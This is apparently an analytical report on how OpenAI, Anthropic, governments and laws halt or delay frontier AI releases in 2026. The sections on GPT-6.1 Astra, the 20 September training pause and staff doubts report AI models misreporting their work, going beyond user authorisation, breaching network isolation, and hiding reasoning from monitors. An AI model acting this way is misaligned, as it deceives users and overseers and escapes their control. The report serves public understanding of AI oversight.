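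The requirements for release are vaguer. In the 1 September post, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra's Critical abilities and must quickly detect and contain unauthorised actions by the model. It did not say what score would have counted as failure. The critique of the framework quoted above had said it was very unclear how much assurance would be enough for High models, and this was also true for Critical ones.

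The partial halt has a good defence. A complete stop would have blocked some safety work, such as testing the model's behaviour and training it to respect restrictions, and OpenAI moved that work to the secure environments first. The framework also asks the Safety Advisory Group to keep its recommendations as targeted as possible while still dealing with the risk. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Glaese said that researchers could not proceed with their workloads until these met the requirements, however long that took. This is arguably a better rule than the one in the framework, since it stops the dangerous work and lets the rest go on. But OpenAI adopted it in place of the written rule when following that rule was about to become burdensome.

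Outside organisations checked parts of the evidence. Irregular tested Astra's hacking, the UK AI Security Institute studied how well people could monitor it, and SecureBio, a non-profit research group, tested its knowledge of biology. OpenAI alone decided, through its usual internal process, whether the safeguards were sufficient. It published a summary of the report behind that decision, leaving out details that might help attackers. Later in September, when Astra was already on sale, OpenAI promised to let outside organisations assess its safety arguments and most important safeguards during training and before and after release, as Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reports.

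### How much of a stop it was

By the definitions used for the other cases, the clause and the related duty to have safeguards in place count as a hit, because they required OpenAI to hold work back, and OpenAI delayed the general release and restricted the hacking abilities that had triggered the threshold. The hit is modest because the delay lasted less than about a month, its exact length is unknown, and part of it was probably due to Hugging Face. A forecaster who took "halt further development" literally would have been wrong about development and far too pessimistic about the release.

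This time, unlike with ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI publicly admitted that some of its protections were inadequate for a model it wanted to sell, and accepted visible setbacks as a result. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns. The case makes it more likely that OpenAI would honour the framework again, at least if the fix takes weeks, but there is still no evidence of what it would do if the fix took a year.

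Reporters were unsure how seriously to take the slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) asked whether AI companies would slow themselves down or their financial ambitions would win. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were limiting and delaying some models but not stopping. Anthropic responded that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause, though by the end of November it had postponed a training run of its own.

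OpenAI went from "very far" from normal to a general launch in 16 days, which gives the sceptics some support. But Glaese was talking about research systems as a whole, and on 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. A company can secure one finished model for customers well before it has rebuilt the environments where it trains the next ones.

### The promised rewrite

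On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment and to reflect more capable models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already under way. When OpenAI confirmed Astra's rating two weeks later, its *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by early December. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on one. It also proposed that companies have structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. The aim is a full safety case, but OpenAI called this an aspiration and doubted that anyone could yet make a safety case for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

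By November the company had put part of this into practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI also wrote that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs more time to meet its standards, and gave GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor it had declined to release, as an example. This promise is broader than the halt clause because it does not depend on a capability threshold, but it is harder to use as a forecast because OpenAI did not set out which findings would lead to a pause. The 2025 framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for assessing the safeguards of every deployment it covers. In the November post, OpenAI wrote only that decisions "may be reviewed" with the group. A blog post does not replace a policy, but it is worth checking whether the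 policy's new text adopts this looser wording.

Until then, the April 2025 clause is the only one published, and Astra has changed what it implies for cybersecurity. OpenAI now has safeguards that it considers sufficient for a model rated Critical in that area, so another such rating may not interrupt anything, just as the High rating in biology became routine after ChatGPT agent.

A halt is more likely to come over biology, where OpenAI rated Astra High and the model passed none of the four current tests for Critical. OpenAI has begun to prepare for that threshold, with four detailed threat scenarios, a two-day workshop for 25 scientists and biosecurity experts, and a growing list of possible safeguards. But it has not published a Critical standard for biology. If a model came close to the threshold before OpenAI had written one, the clause would again call for a halt, and this time OpenAI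 could not count on repairs already being under way for another reason.

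## GPT-6.1 Astra: a release cancelled for reasons outside the thresholds, September 2026

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model misreported its own work more often than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for either fault. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public about seven weeks later.

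### What the tests found

Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the Wall Street Journal broke the story and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, where it would take on more complex tasks with less human help.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had and had not done. She said it also continued tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports. The model had, however, improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is finished.

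Jain called this a trade-off. Training that rewards persistence can make a model both more useful and less obedient. For example, a user might ask an agent to repair a program when the repair needs a database that the agent has no permission to open. A lazy agent gives up, and a well-behaved one asks the user. An agent that has learned mainly to finish its tasks may look for another way into the database and leave this out of its summary.

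Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", or in how it told users about its work. OpenAI published test figures for GPT-6 Astra, which looked for a way around a blocked task 19% of the time, but does not appear to have published any for GPT-6.1 Astra. Without the equivalent figure, outsiders can't tell whether the newer model missed the bar narrowly, as "didn't quite" suggests, or by a long way.

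They also can't tell how much of this behaviour OpenAI would accept. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK AI Security Institute had found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. OpenAI had released that model anyway, so it did not prohibit all such behaviour.

### Why the framework gave no warning

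In mid-September, a forecaster using the April 2025 framework would have expected the October release to go ahead. GPT-6 Astra was already rated Critical in cybersecurity, so its successor would probably get the same rating, and OpenAI had just judged its safeguards sufficient for a model at that level. The forecaster would therefore have thought a crossing very likely, but not a finding that safeguards were insufficient. Most of the chance of a stop lay in the last term of the decomposition at the start, which covers stops for reasons outside the rule.

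The framework includes deception in a research category, a kind of risk that OpenAI studies but for which it has not defined High or Critical levels. Deception is also a factor in judging whether safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough. OpenAI did not specify in either place how much deception would stop a release, and a model does not cross a threshold by exceeding a user's permission.

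OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra also separates these subjects. The alignment chapter covers the tests of whether the model deceived users and obeyed restrictions, and the preparedness chapter gives the ratings under the framework.

OpenAI gave one hint outside the framework that a model might fail on alignment alone, whatever its capability ratings. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* lists a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" among the new precautions for that model and similar ones. But the check applied before staff used a model, and OpenAI did not publish a pass mark for it. Forecasters could use it to raise their estimated chance of a stop slightly, but not to predict that GPT-6.1 Astra would be the model stopped.

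### Did the general duty to minimise risk cover it?

One can reasonably argue that the framework did require this stop. It bars the release of a High model until OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" its risks, and GPT-6.1 Astra was very probably High or Critical in cybersecurity. A model skilled at hacking that ignores limits and misreports its actions is more dangerous than an equally skilled one that does neither. OpenAI had said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that its cyber protections covered harm from misalignment as well as misuse. On this view, the test results showed that one of the safeguards, the model's own good behaviour, had become too weak.

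Another OpenAI policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, gives this argument some support. The company wrote it in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law. It covers catastrophic and systemic risks, and in some cases applies to internal use where a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI had therefore already accepted that a model's conduct could matter as much as its knowledge.

However, in the published remarks Jain discussed users, permissions and honest reporting, not a High or Critical rating or harm on the catastrophic scale that the framework covers. An agent that uses the wrong tool and hides that it did so can be unfit for sale without posing a risk on that scale. OpenAI may also have considered severe harm, but it did not give this as the reason.

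The argument also gives a forecaster little help. If any fault in a High model's behaviour could mean that OpenAI had not sufficiently minimised the risk, the clause is consistent with every possible cancellation and every possible release. In the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI acknowledges that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. This fault is a milder form of the one that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, yet OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. An outsider could not have predicted from the general duty which of the two models OpenAI would release.

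Under the definitions used for the other cases, this stop counts as a miss for the framework, because OpenAI cancelled a general release when no specific halting condition required it to.

### What continued, and how long the public waited

According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, Jain said that OpenAI would investigate the cause of the faults, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. Jain also said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, so the cancellation does not show that staff stopped using GPT-6.1 Astra.

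The problem was specific to GPT-6.1 Astra and did not hold up the whole 6.1 generation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the new Sol's prices with those of GPT-6.1 Sol, so GPT-6.1 Sol was on sale before mid-November. OpenAI had also launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the cancellation, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

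OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, 75 days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Part of that wait would have happened even without the cancellation, because GPT-6.1 Astra was not due until October.

| If GPT-6.1 Astra had launched on | Days after GPT-6 Astra | Extra wait until 17 November |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October | 28 | 47 days |
| 31 October | 58 | 17 days |

The cancellation therefore left the public without a stronger Astra for about two and a half to seven weeks. This estimate counts only OpenAI's own models and assumes that GPT-6.2 Astra is at least as good as the cancelled model, which outsiders can't check. GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra, but not dramatically. It scored 5.2 points higher on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost, but Irregular found no improvement in its hacking tests.

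A forecaster in September would have benefited from asking how soon OpenAI could replace the model. A company loses much more by cancelling a model if the successor is a year away than if it can retrain the same base model and launch again within weeks. OpenAI cancelled the model on the eve of its developer conference, and on the day that Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes. Competition therefore did not prevent this stop, but OpenAI lost fairly little by it, so the cancellation is weak evidence about whether the company would give up a model that it could not soon replace.

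OpenAI may also have wanted to look careful after a summer of security incidents. Jain spoke to the Journal for its story, so the company had some influence over how the news came out. But a new failure in the same area was easy to spot in GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI disclosed one in the system card, which a company interested only in appearances would have had reason to leave out.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first public model to reach the High threshold in AI self-improvement. OpenAI released it with what it called its strongest safeguards yet, and expanded monitoring and tightened containment during internal training and testing. The release came within two months of OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra over faults that no threshold covers.

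### The training pause of 20 September to 1 October

When the cancellation became public, OpenAI had already paused training for a different reason. On 20 September, an agent meant to work offline during training found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models while it closed the gap and tested the fix. It restarted frontier training on 1 October, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

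OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results. The pause followed a containment failure involving a model that OpenAI said was not GPT-6.1 Astra, Mint reports. The two events are easy to confuse because they overlapped and both involved agents exceeding their limits. The pause may have made it harder to retrain GPT-6.1 Astra in time for October, but OpenAI did not cite it as a reason for the cancellation, and the pause ended only three days after the cancellation became public.

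The pause did not stop a release, and the framework's thresholds did not trigger it. OpenAI said, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, that its safety case for the training had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. That assumption was false, so the company stopped. This stopping rule was clear enough that anyone who already knew the assumption could have forecast the pause on hearing about the incident, but the public learned of the assumption only after it had failed.

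### Safety cases and reviews at each stage

On 18 November OpenAI explained how it now decides whether a model can move closer to public release. It divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review before each move to the next. The table is based on the detailed account in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections | What OpenAI examines before the next stage |
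|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring | The model's alignment, and how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour |
| Internal deployment | Staff, for practical work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | Alignment, misuse classifiers and monitoring | More alignment and safety tests, resistance to attack, and alerts from internal use; outside tests for the most capable models |
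| External deployment | People and organisations generally | Alignment, misuse classifiers and later investigation of suspicious users | |

OpenAI relies on isolation during training because it does not yet trust alignment to prevent harm at that stage. As a model gains access to more systems, isolation prevents less harm and the model's conduct matters more. A model that hides what it has done is both less aligned and harder to monitor, which weakens two of the protections at once. This makes the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra easier to understand.

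These reviews rightly cover honesty, obedience to limits and how well monitors work, the concerns that stopped a release in September and that the capability thresholds leave out. But their results are harder to forecast from outside. A threshold describes a level of ability, however loosely, so a forecaster can compare it with published tests and make a prediction that could prove wrong. A policy of releasing models that pass the company's own review is compatible with whatever the company does. Similarly, OpenAI will keep its ban on internet access during training until better safeguards justify relaxing it, but it has not explained what those improvements would be.

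The difference is smaller in practice than on paper, because the framework never said how effective safeguards against misuse had to be to pass. A forecaster who uses stage reviews instead of thresholds loses a rough guide to the first half of the condition, but the thresholds gave little guidance on the second.

System cards offer a partial substitute, because OpenAI reports the same kinds of alignment tests for each model. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on honesty and staying within scope, and OpenAI cancelled it. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but slightly worse on reporting obstacles, and OpenAI released it. This suggests that OpenAI judges each model against the previous one and tolerates small declines. But two decisions are too few to establish such a rule, and OpenAI usually publishes a system card at launch, too late to forecast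 the release. thezvi adds that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so steady scores may hide worse behaviour.

Outside assessors may eventually reveal more. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised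 in September. Even with full access, reports published after months of work would be more useful for checking past decisions than for predicting the next launch.

For now, a simple count of releases and cancellations may be the best guide. Between 3 September and mid-November, OpenAI released at least six models in the GPT-6 series to the public (GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol) and cancelled the release of one, GPT-6.1 Astra. That is about 14%, not far from the one in ten assumed for stops outside the rule in the invented example at the start. The sample is tiny, and the true rate could be higher because outsiders may never learn of a model that OpenAI holds back at the first review, before it has set a launch date. They heard about GPT-6.1 Astra only once a launch was planned.

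### Staff doubts about unreleased models

On 24 November, a week after the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. According to Daily Sabah's summary of the report, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. There was also debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

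The sources worried mainly that reinforcement learning can teach a capable model to earn its reward by getting around its restrictions, and that models were increasingly hiding their reasoning or giving explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. In some tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to control, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

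OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Both responses are consistent with further halts, but neither company committed to holding back any particular model or said what result would make it do so.

The Axios report is useful evidence that the concern is widespread, but two dozen anonymous sources can't show what share of staff hold it, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Employees also don't usually decide on releases. Some told Axios they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. If they are right, staff doubts would be a poor guide to what the companies will do. The report also doesn't identify a new release stop. As with Anthropic's Model 2, an unreleased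 model counts as a release stop only if the company had planned to release it.

It does affect what kind of stop a forecaster should expect. The sources' worries are close to the faults OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra, and neither company's halting conditions deal with them well. OpenAI has no release threshold for deception, and Anthropic's threshold for sabotage by AI systems cannot trigger its commitments to delay. If the employees are right and executives listen to them, the next stops may be limits on access. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that one option under consideration is to offer the strongest models only through business, scientific and mathematical products. The public could then get some of a model's benefits without direct access to it, an outcome that no capability threshold would have given forecasters reason to expect.

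## Laws, government requests and proposed joint thresholds

In every case so far, the company that a halting condition was meant to restrain could also rewrite or interpret the condition. A law, a government or an agreement among rivals could take some of these decisions away from the company. As of early December 2026, however, the clearest case of outsiders holding back a release was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI restricted because of an informal government request, not a law.

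### What the laws require of a framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's capability thresholds and how the company considers safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. But the law does not set the thresholds or define adequate safeguards, so a company can comply with the law even if its framework contains no halting condition.

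The company can also amend its framework at any time. It must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. A forecaster could therefore be relying on a clause the company has already replaced.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislature removed this ban in amendments that made the act similar to California's law.

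The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Unlike the two state laws, the code includes a halting condition. Signatories must define an acceptable level of systemic risk and may proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must reduce the risks first, if necessary by withholding, restricting or withdrawing the model. Each company writes its own criteria, as in a voluntary framework, but must show them to the EU's AI Office.

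| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a company follow its own text? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the code |
| May it amend the text? | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | Yes, on similar terms | Yes, if it informs the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
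| Can it stop a release? | No | No | The company must hold back a model if it finds the risk unacceptable, and the European Commission can require it to restrict or withdraw one |

None of these laws requires a company to stop a release just because a model has crossed a capability threshold. The EU's law comes closest, and its fines are much larger. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million in California, while the EU's could reach $1.5 billion.

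SB 53 gives companies more reason not to break their safety rules, but hardly any more reason not to rewrite them. It may therefore lead some companies to amend a clause they would otherwise have ignored. It also encourages vague writing, because a company that has promised only "appropriate" safeguards is much less likely to be caught breaking its promise than one that has promised to block 99% of attacks. The law still helps forecasters, because they can at least see when a company rewrites a rule.

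SB 53's definition of a frontier model may leave a larger gap. The law counts a model as frontier only if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations than that, and many with far fewer, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网. Anthropic may still be a covered developer because of its larger models, but the duties for each new frontier model may not apply to some of its most capable products.

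### OpenAI's legal text and its voluntary one

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how its practices align with the Californian law and the EU code. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said that the Preparedness Framework covered internal practices beyond what the law requires.

OpenAI's duty to halt development of a Critical model is in its Preparedness Framework. If the separate document that OpenAI offers as its legal framework does not repeat that duty, California might be unable to enforce it as part of that framework. The state could still accuse the company of misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, but that would be harder to prove. The Midas Project based its February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on the Preparedness Framework, and it is unclear whether a similar complaint would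 succeed now.

The new document covers the four risks that signatories to the EU code must assess: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier, so European law has brought a closely related risk back into the company's published policies, although it lets OpenAI decide how much manipulation would be too much.

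### GPT-5.6 Sol: a stop that came from Washington

On 26 June 2026 OpenAI announced its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but gave access only to selected customers. According to The Next Web (2026), the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release and was approving each customer's access. No American company had previously launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list. About 20 partners could use the model while the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated it. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions.

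The government had little formal authority for the request. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order telling agencies to build a voluntary framework for vetting models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework did not exist yet and that OpenAI described the limited launch as a transitional arrangement. Published accounts mention no law that would have stopped OpenAI from refusing. But a company that depends on the government for contracts, export rules and goodwill may not feel free to refuse, and Anthropic's dispute with the administration over Mythos had shown that conflict was possible.

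The restriction ended around 9 July, after roughly 13 days. OpenAI had planned to make the model generally available within weeks (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026), and Fortune reported that people would spend two more weeks attacking the safeguards before the full launch. Some of the delay might therefore have happened without the request, though OpenAI attributed the phased rollout to the government.

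The halting condition in OpenAI's framework allowed a general release of Sol. OpenAI judged the model to be below Critical in cybersecurity because, in tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. OpenAI also called the model's safeguards its most robust yet. The company still restricted and delayed the general release, so this case is a miss by the definitions used for the other cases.

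A forecaster would have done better to read the executive order. It made a government review of the next major model fairly likely, though nothing in it suggested that officials would choose the model's customers.

### A confidential review and a public accord

The federal review framework existed by September, but the government kept it confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, advocacy groups urged the president to publish it. Google took part in the voluntary process with Gemini 4 Argon later that month. The framework may restrain companies effectively, but outsiders cannot use it to make a forecast because they don't know what finding would lead officials to ask for a delay, or how long officials would expect it to last.

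The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is public and only about a page long. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, agreed to four layers of control:

- Internal controls to monitor models during training and use, and to keep them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team to check that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
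- An independent committee of the board to receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law later.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published those it had agreed with the companies. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company is to form its safety team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a first compliance meeting of the board committee. The companies have no deadline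 for their auditors to finish.

An auditor could help judge whether safeguards are sufficient, the judgement that mattered most in the worked example at the start. But the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company can therefore choose who examines it and, to some extent, how. The four layers do not include a capability threshold or a duty to delay a model while the company fixes a fault, so the accord contains no halting condition.

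### From a letter to a number

The accord calls for each company to check itself more carefully, while other proposals from 2026 would have companies stop at the same point. In 2023, *Coordinated Pausing* had already proposed that if one developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, all participants would pause related work until they had adequate precautions. It cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

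The statement *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, is less specific. It names no measure, limit or body to check compliance, so it cannot be scored as a forecast. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that its signatories, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. They did not call for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that no company or country could slow development alone. OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company.

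OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should track how well their models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a passage of N tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(actual token, given the tokens before it)

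Perplexity is the exponential of L, and lower values of both mean better predictions. OpenAI measures L on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and the model that began to solve long-standing mathematical problems scored about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from about 37% to 47% between the two models.

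Developers would agree on a first limit and commit not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki's example is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. The proposal has the same form as an ordinary halting condition but uses a number instead of a capability threshold. However, it would halt development rather than releases, so a company could stay under the limit and keep releasing new products.

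Pachocki did not set the number, and the choice would matter a great deal. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. If the limit were 0.70, near the range where Pachocki expects new and unknown abilities, a developer at 0.76 would reach it in about two years and nine months at the old pace, but in less than five months at the new one. At the new pace, there might be very little time to agree on the milestone and then meet it.

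### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea of shared measures but thinks loss alone would be a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it misses reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The table gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, with figures from IT之家's Chinese report, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

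| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Pachocki had acknowledged this weakness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4 in pretraining, although OpenAI released it almost three years later. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss might therefore have permitted most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

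Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make the number look worse without making the model weaker. Companies are usually tempted to inflate their benchmark scores, but a limit would give them a reason to make their models seem less capable than they are. The third objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

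Kaplan proposes using several measures together: capability after all training, the ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would be harder to game than a single number, but also harder to turn into a rule, because the companies would have to decide what happens when a model exceeds the limit on one measure but not on another. Kaplan's objections seem right, but Pachocki did propose "other measurements" alongside perplexity, so their positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Neither has published a value for a limit, a test for the milestone or a penalty for crossing early.

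### Who would check

OpenAI's figures come from its own code, which rivals cannot run their models on. Other companies use different data and divide text into tokens differently, so a figure of 0.76 at one company may not be equivalent to 0.76 at another. Pachocki believes developers can find ways to compare their models if they aim for transparency.

Outside evaluators with access to internal data could do the checking. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed several organisations in the company and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. These organisations would verify measures such as the share of AI research done by AI and how computing power is allocated.

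METR has already tried something similar. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw confidential evidence and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. These redactions might be tolerable for a joint limit, since other companies need to know only whether a developer has crossed it. But they would have to trust the evaluator's judgment, and METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

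Rules about activities are even harder to check than rules about scores. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research meant to make future models more capable, but it exempts safety and security work. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which work is exempt. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) define the term for use in limits on computing power. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let companies relabel actual capabilities research as something else.

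Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed measures for Congress on 30 November, including risk assessments before each new training run, testing by the government or licensed organisations, and a regulator able to ban the release of a model that is too dangerous, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Such a regulator could stop a release even if the company had judged its safeguards sufficient. Forecasters have no bill text yet from which to estimate when the regulator would act.

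### Why coverage matters

If a joint condition bound every developer able to cross the limit, it would remove the reason for competitor clauses, because developers would have no careless rival to cite. It could also make Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors more likely to apply, since outside checks would supply the strong evidence about rivals that the promise requires.

A single developer outside the agreement restores every member's competitive reason to release. Suppose the members hold back unless an outsider releases, in which case they invoke their competitor clauses and release at once. If there are k outsiders, each releasing independently with probability q, the chance that the members release is the chance that at least one outsider does, which is 1 − (1 − q)^k.

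| Developers outside the agreement | Members release if q is 10% | Members release if q is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| One | 10% | 50% |
| Two | 19% | 75% |
| Four | 34% | 94% |

The number of members in the agreement makes no difference in this example. Members could avoid the problem by giving up their competitor clauses, but few would want to while a capable rival stayed outside.

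The existing agreements are far from complete. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting for the White House Accord but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. No Chinese developer signed either. A federal law could bind all the American companies, but an agreement covering Chinese developers would need China's cooperation. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* also raises the question of whether developers of open-weight models would accept a cap.

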